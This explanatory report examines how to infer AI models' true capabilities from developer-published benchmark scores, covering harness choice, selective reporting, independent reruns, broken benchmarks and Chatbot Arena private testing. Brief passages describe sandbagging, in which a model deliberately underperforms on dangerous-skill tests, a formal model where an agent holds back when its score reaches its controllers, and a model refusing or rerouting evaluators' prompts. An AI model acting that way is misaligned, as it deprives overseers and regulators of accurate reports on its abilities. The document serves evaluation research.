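# Inferring true AI capabilities from evaluation reports that respond to developer incentives

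## What does an evaluation report measure, and what has to be inferred from it?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, the usual test is a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. The companies that build the models run many of these tests themselves and publish some of the results when they release a model, in a launch announcement and a longer technical document called a system card. Customers use these results to choose products, investors use them to judge companies, and regulators consider them when deciding what precautions a model needs.

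Readers of an evaluation report want to know the model's capability, meaning what it can do when a competent user makes a serious effort to get it to perform. Nobody observes that directly. Readers see a number that a company obtained under conditions it chose and then decided to publish, and the company gains or loses by the impression the number makes. Readers have to infer the capability from that number, using methods from older fields such as educational testing and the economics of disclosure.

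### From capability to report

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a score of 99.9% on a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of small turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with a human. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the benchmark, tested Astra as well, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists twelve scores for the same model on the same set of games:

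| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model computes before it acts. A harness is the software that provides a model's tools and memory during a test and sets its number of attempts. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

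Astra's capability at such games is the same in all twelve cells, but its performance varies with the elicitation used in each cell. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (extra training) and computing time that a tester uses to bring out a capability. Performance under one elicitation is the average score the model would reach over unlimited repeats of that cell's test. The recorded score comes from the runs ARC Prize actually made, so it also reflects luck. The report is the 99.9% figure in OpenAI's announcement.

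A model's elicited performance can fall far below its capability. Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long, so Sol had to work out each game afresh at each step. With its reasoning retained and long conversations condensed, Sol scored 38.3%.

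Chance has a smaller effect on scores. In the Provider Adapter column, Astra scored 1.3 points higher at "high" effort than at "max", most likely by chance. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points" (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026). Noise of that size cannot explain why Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort when using the Standard harness.

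Developers also choose which scores to print. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's figure for "max" effort. The announcement gives 99.9%, which matches the figure for "high" effort, and OpenAI states on the page that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." The same row of the results table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, a score from the Standard harness, while a footnote discloses that Astra ran on OpenAI's own harness. Every number in the row is accurate, but comparing the two scores directly overstates the improvement. Many readers missed the footnote, and the comparison spread widely. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had printed it too, and gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%.

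### The chain as a model

Two lines capture most of this:

score = capability + test error

report = R(all the scores, the developer's incentives)

The test error has a systematic part, the bias, which recurs whenever the tester uses the same harness and settings, and a random part, which varies from run to run. R is the reporting rule by which a developer decides what to publish, given its results and incentives. From the twelve scores above, a developer could report 99.9% by publishing the best result, 62.7% by publishing the best result on the interface that all competitors share, 71.5% by publishing a plain average, or 17.5% if it wanted its model to look weak. All four reports would be truthful, so a reader needs some idea of R to learn much from the published number.

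Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate a market of developers, buyers, funders and regulators under the best-result rule, so a published score rises when a new measurement beats the old one and never falls. They assume this behaviour and do not test it, though OpenAI's stated rule for Astra fits the assumption well.

Besides a model's capability, an outsider may want to infer its deployment status, in particular whether the company already uses it internally. Capability does not determine deployment status, since a very capable model may sit in a test environment while a weaker one writes much of the company's code. Company statements about deployment pass through a reporting rule, just as scores do. On 7 August 2026, nearly four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced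 a pause in "internal activities involving Astra" that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Those activities could have been training and testing, or everyday work. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published at launch, refers to the company's "internal development and deployment" of the model, which establishes that some internal deployment took place but not its extent or purpose.

### Two opposed incentives

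Market incentives push developers towards high scores. Dave and Truong's group treat a model's capability as a credence good, in economic terms, meaning that buyers cannot directly assess its quality and rely on published scores instead. Funders also allocate capital partly by scores, so a high score helps pay for the next model. Forlini adds the incentives of recruiting engineers and, in OpenAI's case, a possible stock market listing in 2027. In the economic model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), firms also gain by steering benchmark design towards tasks on which they have an advantage, and they gain more when the stakes attached to the scores are higher.

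Safety rules give developers a reason to want low scores. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical", the requirement also covers development, whether or not the company plans a release. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, because it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists some of the consequences: parts of development and release were delayed by several weeks, advanced security work was at first restricted to a group of testers, and safeguards sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks.

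*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) isolates this second incentive in a formal result. In its model, an agent knows its own capability and can perform on a test at any level from zero up to that capability. With some probability, the score reaches whoever will control the agent afterwards. If that probability is zero, the agent performs at its full capability. As the probability rises, so does the incentive to hold back. This change comes from how others use the result, since the test itself stays the same.

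A company can act on that incentive by publishing results only for the version of a model that already has its safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) points out that this makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) raises the possibility that a company could also train a model to underperform on tests of dangerous skills. Deliberate underperformance on a test, whether the developer or the model chooses it, is called sandbagging.

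Whether a developer benefits more from a high score or a low one depends on the skill. Hardly anyone pays for a model because it knows how to make a pathogen, and no safeguard depends on how well it plays puzzle games. Cybersecurity skill can both attract customers and require safeguards. In its launch announcement, OpenAI advertises a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and reports the Critical rating on the same page. Because the rating has a downside for the company, it is some evidence that the model has the skill. It would be stronger evidence if companies that defend computer networks were not also prospective customers for that skill.

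### How far a report should move a reader

Readers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a developer's announcement should change their estimate of a model's abilities. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader initially thinks a new model has a 40% chance of having some commercially valuable skill (the prior). The developer would announce success 95% of the time if the model has the skill, and 30% of the time if it doesn't, because the developer can try several harnesses and report the best result. Out of 1,000 such models, 400 would have the skill, and developers would announce success for 380 of them. They would also announce success for 180 of the 600 models that lack it. Since 380 of the 560 announcements would be correct, an announcement should raise the reader's estimate from 40% to about 68% (the posterior).

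If an independent tester makes the announcement instead, and detects the skill equally often but raises a false alarm in only 5% of cases, there are 380 correct announcements and 30 false ones. The posterior probability is then 93%.

The two sources differ in their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is 95/30, or about 3.2, for the developer and 95/5, or 19, for the tester. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds, so odds of 2 to 3 become roughly 2.1 to 1 after the developer's announcement and 12.7 to 1 after the tester's. A developer that would announce success whatever its results has a ratio of 1, so its announcement should leave the odds unchanged.

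The same arithmetic applies when a developer has an incentive to make its model look weak. Suppose the prior probability that the model has a dangerous skill is again 40%, and the developer would acknowledge the skill in 30% of cases if the model has it and in 2% if it does not. An acknowledgement then has a likelihood ratio of 15 and raises the probability to 91%. If the developer instead reports that it found no such skill, the probability falls only to 32%, because this developer would usually report that whether or not the model had the skill.

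The weak point is the false-alarm rate, the probability that a developer would claim success when the model lacks the skill. Outsiders have to guess this rate because they rarely see the failed attempts behind an announcement. In the commercial example, lowering it from 30% to 10% gives a posterior of 86%, and raising it to 60% gives 51%.

### Why more reports of the same kind may not help

Collecting more scores from the same test set-up cannot separate a model's capability from the test's bias. Suppose a developer reports a score of 80 out of 100. The true level could be 80 and the test unbiased, or the true level could be 70 and the test biased upward by 10 points. If the developer publishes ten more scores from the same set-up, each again reflects the sum of capability and bias, so both explanations fit all eleven scores equally well. Statisticians call this a failure of identification,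 meaning that even an unlimited amount of such data could not single out one value for the true level.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, prove that as the number of rewordings of test questions grows, the average score approaches the model's true score plus any bias from the method of rewording. Averaging evaluation reports likewise reduces random error but leaves any shared bias in place. If single reports scatter by about 5 points around 80, the average of a hundred independent ones scatters by only half a point around 80. But if a reader knows only that the reports overstate capability by 0 to 10 points, the true capability could still be anywhere from 70 to 80. Narrowing that range requires outside information about the bias, such as an anchor measurement, which is one published whatever its outcome.

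Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that users care about whether a system can do mathematics, not about any particular mathematics benchmark, and suggests that using many separate benchmarks should improve the estimate by the law of large numbers, even if each has faults. Averaging reduces the effect of faults that differ from one benchmark to the next, such as mistakes in the answer keys, but not of faults that all the benchmarks share, such as a developer picking the most favourable settings for every test it publishes.

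### Every score rests on a theory of capability

Speaking of a "true 70" assumes that someone has said what the score measures. Jo and Wilson argue that AI testers generally skip this step. Nearly all benchmarks average correct answers, which amounts to adopting classical test theory. In this model from educational testing, an observed score is a true score plus random error that averages zero and is unrelated to ability. Item response theory, a later alternative, uses which questions a test-taker answered correctly to estimate an underlying ability, so two AI models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates if one answered harder questions correctly.

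Both theories were made for people. Jo and Wilson object that the errors of AI systems vary systematically with phrasing, settings and context. They tested seven small open models on eight tasks, putting each question in about 20 alternative wordings. Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the alternatives by up to 15 percentage points, in either direction, and on one task the order of some models reversed. They also briefly checked two larger OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and found generally smaller shifts, of up to about 8 points on one of the two tasks tested. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the shifts may be larger or smaller in current ones.

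Jo and Wilson discuss one reply, that benchmarks are engineering tools and a simple shared number is good enough for a team checking whether this week's version beats last week's. They accept that use, but they object when people outside the laboratory treat the number as a claim about progress or safety, as buyers and regulators do. They propose that testers state, alongside each result, what a higher score should mean and which sources of variation they held fixed.

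The ranking on ARC-AGI-3 depends on which theory of capability is used. ARC Prize's Standard harness compares models under identical minimal conditions, and there Astra scores 62.7%, about twice the 30.2% of Claude Opus 5, a model from the rival company Anthropic. If capability means what a competent user can obtain with serious effort, elaborate harnesses are better evidence, and the gap may vanish. TNW reports that a harness built by the chipmaker Nvidia took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. But a sufficiently elaborate harness solves part of the task itself. ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code during the games, and described the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

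## How far do developers' reported scores depart from independent tests?

The most direct way to measure the bias in a developer's score is for someone else to run the same test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that non-experts struggle to answer even with a web search. Epoch took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score with its own:

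| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
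| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

Epoch AI used a z-test to compare each developer's reported score with its own. The test divides the difference between the two scores by the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in Epoch's score. GPT-5's difference is 0.55 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 59% of the time, a p-value of 0.59. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. None of the eight models has a p-value close to that threshold, and Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare.

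Each of the eight comparisons has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so on its own it would detect an inflated score only if the score were at least 4 to 6 points too high. Pooling the models gives a more sensitive test, but Mistral has to be excluded because it never published a GPQA score, and Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven developers reported scores 1.1 points above Epoch's on average. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is about 1.0 point, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 3.1 points. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no inflation to an inflation of 3 points. A test of this size would detect a true average inflation of 2 points only about half the time.

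The independence assumption is doubtful, because all the scores come from the same 198 questions. The choice of questions alone could produce standard errors of about this size, but the developer's and Epoch's scores share that error, so much of it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. However, the developer's own run adds some noise that the test ignores. Six of the seven differences are positive, and a fair coin would give six or more heads in seven tosses only one time in sixteen. Developers' scores seem likely to be inflated by a point or two on average, and very unlikely to be inflated by 5 points.

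A bias that small can arise without dishonesty. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes runs of gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, on the same questions with different prompts and amounts of randomness in the answers. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. A developer that ran the test a few times and kept the best result would gain a point or two.

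### Wider comparisons

Newer attempts to cover more benchmarks have produced less certain numbers. As a fellow of SPAR, an AI safety research programme, Donahue compared self-reported scores with independent ones (*About This Project*). The data run to 21 March 2026. According to the project's home page, developers' scores are 5.0 percentage points above independent ones on average, with no clear difference between American and Chinese companies. Yet SPAR's *How We Built This*, the project's methodology page, gives a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average. The two figures cannot describe the same average. Donahue's own audit of the project lists 27 methodological problems, including a choice of model variants that favours reasoning models. Until someone resolves the conflict, 5 points is a tentative upper figure.

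LLM Stats' *Coding claims vs hard evidence* compares claimed and independent coding results for 49 models and finds a correlation of 0.79, which suggests that developers' claims put models in roughly the right order. This too is weak evidence, because LLM Stats is a score-aggregating website and its independent evidence includes votes by its own users. The correlation also would not show whether all developers inflated their scores equally, since adding ten points to every claimed score would leave it unchanged.

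Donahue's most useful finding may be how few benchmarks he could compare. He started with 2,315 self-reported scores from one source and 5,031 independent scores from another, but only 15 benchmarks had enough scores from both. Most published results have no independent score to check them against.

### Which benchmarks developers choose

That lack of overlap comes partly from the way developers announce models. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned in the announcements of 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the tenth most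 common appeared in about a quarter.

Developers also disagree about what a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases. Developers also reported their models' scores on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created themselves, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own.

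Developers could produce this pattern by picking tests on which their models did well, but it also has innocent explanations. The sample includes models for images, audio and video, which need their own tests, and 28.1% of the benchmarks were new in 2025, so other developers had had little time to adopt them. Baack and colleagues could not settle the matter because they could not see the results that developers obtained but left out. They also covered only announcements, not the longer system cards. Whatever the motive, readers often have no shared test on which to compare two models.

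Popular benchmarks can also be flawed. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of expert questions. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions came after this report.

### Comparisons with rivals

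Announcements usually set a model's score beside the scores of other models, and the comparison can mislead even when each number is correct. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on models whose weights are public, found that developers reran the competing models under the same set-up in only 8 of the reports. In another 22, they copied some or all of the competitors' scores from elsewhere. Only 8 of the 40 reports included any evaluation by a third party.

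Small differences in set-up matter more when models are compared, because one model's lead over another is usually small. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives an example from 2024. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, when allowed to reason step by step. The competing models had been tested without step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4o scored 87.2% under their conditions. The change in set-up added 1.5 points to GPT-4o's score and increased its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which scored 86.8%, from 0.4 points to 1.9. OpenAI disclosed its method in a caption. Anthropic had earlier compared Opus with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, although a newer GPT-4 was already available. Chan found that the newer version beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with results for both.

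ARC Prize's best scores for GPT-6 Astra were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features, a gap of 37 points, which is over 30 times the average excess in Epoch's GPQA comparison. The same independent tester obtained both scores for the same model on the same day. A check like Epoch's would have shown no excess in OpenAI's 99.9%, because ARC Prize had obtained that score itself. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000 for the best Standard run, and on the games that both harnesses solved, the runs with OpenAI's features used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes).

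Outside endorsements, like scores, can be reported without the conditions behind them. OpenAI's launch announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. ARC Prize specifies in its own report that this result came from the Provider Adapter harness, which Kamradt's quoted statement does not mention.

### Faults that an independent rerun repeats

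Rerunning a faulty test independently reproduces its errors. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. It consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems, the ones that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not specify. For example, one test rejects any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. In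 another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

These faults make models look weaker than they are. OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If a model without inside knowledge could solve none of them, it could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was already 80.9%. OpenAI chose the hardest problems for its audit, so the 59.4% fault rate is not a reliable estimate for the other 362.

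Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, has the opposite effect and raises scores. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies for memorized problems, over 15 turns each. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced both for one problem when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description omitted, and the model's written reasoning contained information about that option from the project's later history. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination adds, so the net error could be in either direction.

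OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. Less than five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. AI agents under human supervision had found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and software engineers had found 249 (34.1%) in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and so has a stake in the results, but its earlier audit implicated its own model and this one reversed its own advice. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's audit of the full set, reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's category is broader because it also includes tasks with tests that an incomplete fix can pass.

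The top score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks can account for at most 70 points, so at least 10 points of the top score came from broken ones. A model could pass a broken task if the tests were lax, if it guessed an unstated requirement, or if it had found the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark, after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

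Independent reruns did not solve the problem of broken tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran all the models on its dashboard with the same set-up, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This removes differences between harnesses, but every model is still tested on the same broken tasks.

### Biases of independent testers

Independent testers have no product to sell, but they often lack the money, access or time to test a model at its best. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far academic research falls behind the strongest available models. From 112,303 records of papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, they identified 18,574 that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education or scientific reasoning. They compared the best model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available when the researchers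 ran their tests. For this they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

The median paper tested a model 10.45 index points below the best available at the time, and the gap has been growing by about 4 points a year. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models one major version and one product tier apart, differ by 7.9 points. The median gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available stated when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the date for the rest, and an estimate that is too late makes the gap too large. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may also have been done more carefully than average, so the typical gap could lie anywhere between the two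 figures.

Weak elicitation adds to the problems caused by the choice of model. Among full-text papers that tested reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. In the rest, readers cannot tell whether a poor result reflects the model's limits or the reasoning mode being off. The audit estimates that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general, so a result for one cheap model without tools can reach doctors or lawmakers as a finding about what AI cannot do. Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the studies, and they caution that a result is not necessarily wrong because the model tested was behind the frontier; a newer model might have failed the same task.

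When independent organisations tried to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

Academic results tend to understate capability and developers' results tend to overstate it, but averaging the two will not give the true level, because the errors have different causes and need not be equal in size. On GPQA Diamond, developers overstate by perhaps a point, while an academic test of a two-year-old model might understate current capability by far more.

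### Why the ease of checking matters

The smallest distortion measured so far is in GPQA Diamond scores, the kind of claim that is easiest to check. The benchmark has a fixed set of questions with one right answer each, and anyone with access to a model can rerun it. It was also the second most popular benchmark in 2025 by Baack and colleagues' ranking, so another tester's result would soon contradict a false score. Chan observed in 2024 that specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct, while headline claims often mislead. A claim to lead the field is harder to check, because the checker must also rerun rival models and decide which settings are fair to all of them. Rerunning a test cannot settle a claim about general programming ability, because the dispute is over what the test measures.

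The good result on GPQA Diamond may owe more to the test's format than to developers' fear of exposure. A short multiple-choice question leaves little room for a clever harness, so developers have less to gain by tuning the set-up. The ARC-AGI-3 scores support this explanation, because the harness mattered a great deal there and OpenAI led with the more favourable of two accurate figures, even though ARC Prize published both on the same day. Checking does far more to keep a reported score accurate than to keep readers from drawing a misleading comparison from it.

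Both explanations imply that Epoch's result does not apply to claims outsiders cannot test. Epoch could only examine public questions and models it could access. Developers have more freedom over the set-up of a private benchmark or an internal test for dangerous skills, and less risk of being contradicted, so the distortion there is probably larger than a point or two. For dangerous skills, the reported scores may be too low rather than too high. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that even where Epoch and Artificial Analysis have rerun tests, their scores are not the ones people cite most often.

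## What can be inferred when only the best result is published?

A developer that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score will usually overstate how good that version is, even if every test was fair. The top-scoring version is probably better than the others, but it probably also had better luck on the test. The size of the overstatement depends on how many versions the developer tried and how noisy the test is. The best evidence on both comes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a website that ranks language models by public vote.

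A visitor to the site types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the rating system used in chess:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 20 points should win 53%. Many models have similar scores, so a lead of 20 points can put a model several places higher in the ranking.

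### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Developers can test unreleased models on the site under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, measured the extent of this testing. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. The researchers combined records of about 2 million votes with 5,864 contests that they ran themselves between January and March 2025, in which they asked the anonymous models who had made them. The site discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so these contests did not affect the ranking.

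Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, while Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. These counts are approximate because models can misidentify their developers and a sample of about 150 contests a day can miss variants. Meta then made one model public, and it appeared in second place.

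The site's operators replied that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. This stops a developer from attaching one variant's score to another, but it does not remove the selection, because a developer can release whichever variant scored highest.

Singh's group also tried the strategy. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The group then submitted two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

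Arena replied to the study that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so their scores differed by no more than normal statistical noise. (Arena gives the lower score as 1054.) The study's intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy and 15 for the difference between them, so chance would produce a gap of 17 points or more about 27% of the time. Arena is right that the gap is noise, but a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from it. The 38-point gap between the two different variants has a standard error of about 17, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did like one variant more than the other.

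### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants. Each has the same true score, and each measured score includes a random error that follows a normal distribution with standard error σ. The best measured score will on average exceed the true score by

expected overstatement = m(N) × σ

where m(N) is the average of the largest of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To calculate it, let F(x) be the probability that one draw falls below x. All N draws fall below x with probability F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x), so the largest draw tends to lie further to the right than a typical one. The area between the two curves, the integral of F(x) − F(x)^N, is m(N). It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With 27 variants and a standard error of 10 points, the best score is about 20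 points too high.

The overstatement grows more slowly once a developer has tried a few variants. In this example, going from 1 variant to 10 adds 15 points, and going from 10 to 50 adds 7 more.

On Chatbot Arena, σ depends mainly on the number of votes. Over n votes between evenly matched models, the win rate has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points, and each percentage point is worth about 7 points of score. That makes σ roughly 347/√n, if the opponents' scores are already well known and there are no ties. The expected overstatement for equally good variants is then:

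| Votes per variant | Standard error | 2 variants | 10 variants | 27 variants | 50 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

These figures are much smaller than the ones that first drew attention to the study. The preprint simulated the gain from private testing and reported about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, which are hard to reconcile. The later conference slides by Singh and colleagues kept the simulation of two competing developers but gave no figure for the gain. By the formula above, the scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points to produce the first result and 27 points to produce the second. Noise in the votes cannot explain either, since it is about 11 points even with only 1,000 votes.

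The operators made much the same objection in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. They argued that the simulated gain depended entirely on a spread the researchers had chosen, and that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with sampling noise. The operators' own simulation, which started from real Arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points from 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. The table gives 14 for the same case, so their estimate is plausible. For a developer with 27 variants and a few thousand votes on each, a reasonable estimate of the gain from luck is 10 to 15 points, so "100 points" and "negligible" are both poor descriptions.

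Arena also points out that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release. Those votes played no part in choosing the winner, so they are unbiased. If 1,000 votes from private testing overstate the winner's score by 22 points, pooling them with 2,000 fresh votes cuts the overstatement to about 7. Using only the fresh votes would remove it. Luck therefore inflates the score mostly at launch, when announcements and news reports quote it.

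### How much of the winner's lead is real

Developers rarely test identical variants. If the variants differ in ability, choosing the highest score helps find the best one, and the operators argue that helping developers do this is part of a benchmark's purpose. A reader then has to estimate how much of the winner's lead is real and how much is luck.

The standard method is shrinkage, which moves a noisy estimate towards the average of its group. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ and each measurement has a standard error of σ. The expected real share of a variant's lead over the group average is

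real share = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the true differences are as large as the measurement errors, half the lead is real. With 27 variants and a standard error of 10 points, the winner's average lead divides as follows:

| Spread of true scores (τ) | Winner's measured lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 22 | 4 | 18 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

A larger measured lead can be due less to luck than a smaller one. When the variants differ greatly in capability, the one with the highest score is usually the most capable, and chance affects which one comes first only when they are close.

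Outsiders seldom know τ, but the two Aya-Vision-32B variants allow a rough estimate. The squared gap between their scores, minus the average contribution of measurement error, implies a τ of about 24 points. At that value, about four-fifths of a typical lead would be real. One pair of models is very weak evidence, though. The researchers also picked two variants that were good at different things, and variants from a routine series of training runs might be much more alike.

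Even a real lead may reflect what Arena's voters like rather than what the model can do. Developers receive users' requests from the private tests and can train on them. Singh's group trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data and found that a larger share of Arena data improved results on ArenaHard, an automated test based on Arena requests, by up to 112% in relative terms, but did little for other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model as judge, so the experiment did not measure a gain in human votes. That is a fair objection to the 112% figure, but the experiment still shows that a developer can improve on Arena-style questions without improving much elsewhere. Fresh votes would confirm such an improvement, because the new voters would share the old voters' tastes.

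The Decoder quotes the operators as saying it is "a positive thing" if testing helps developers match people's preferences. That may be right for someone choosing a chatbot. But as developers get better at pleasing voters, the score becomes less informative for someone who wants to know whether a model can write reliable software or design an experiment.

### When the number of attempts is unknown

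Most announcements do not disclose how many variants the developer tested. A reader can still correct the published score by listing plausible numbers of variants, giving each a probability, and subtracting the probability-weighted average of the overstatement expected for each number.

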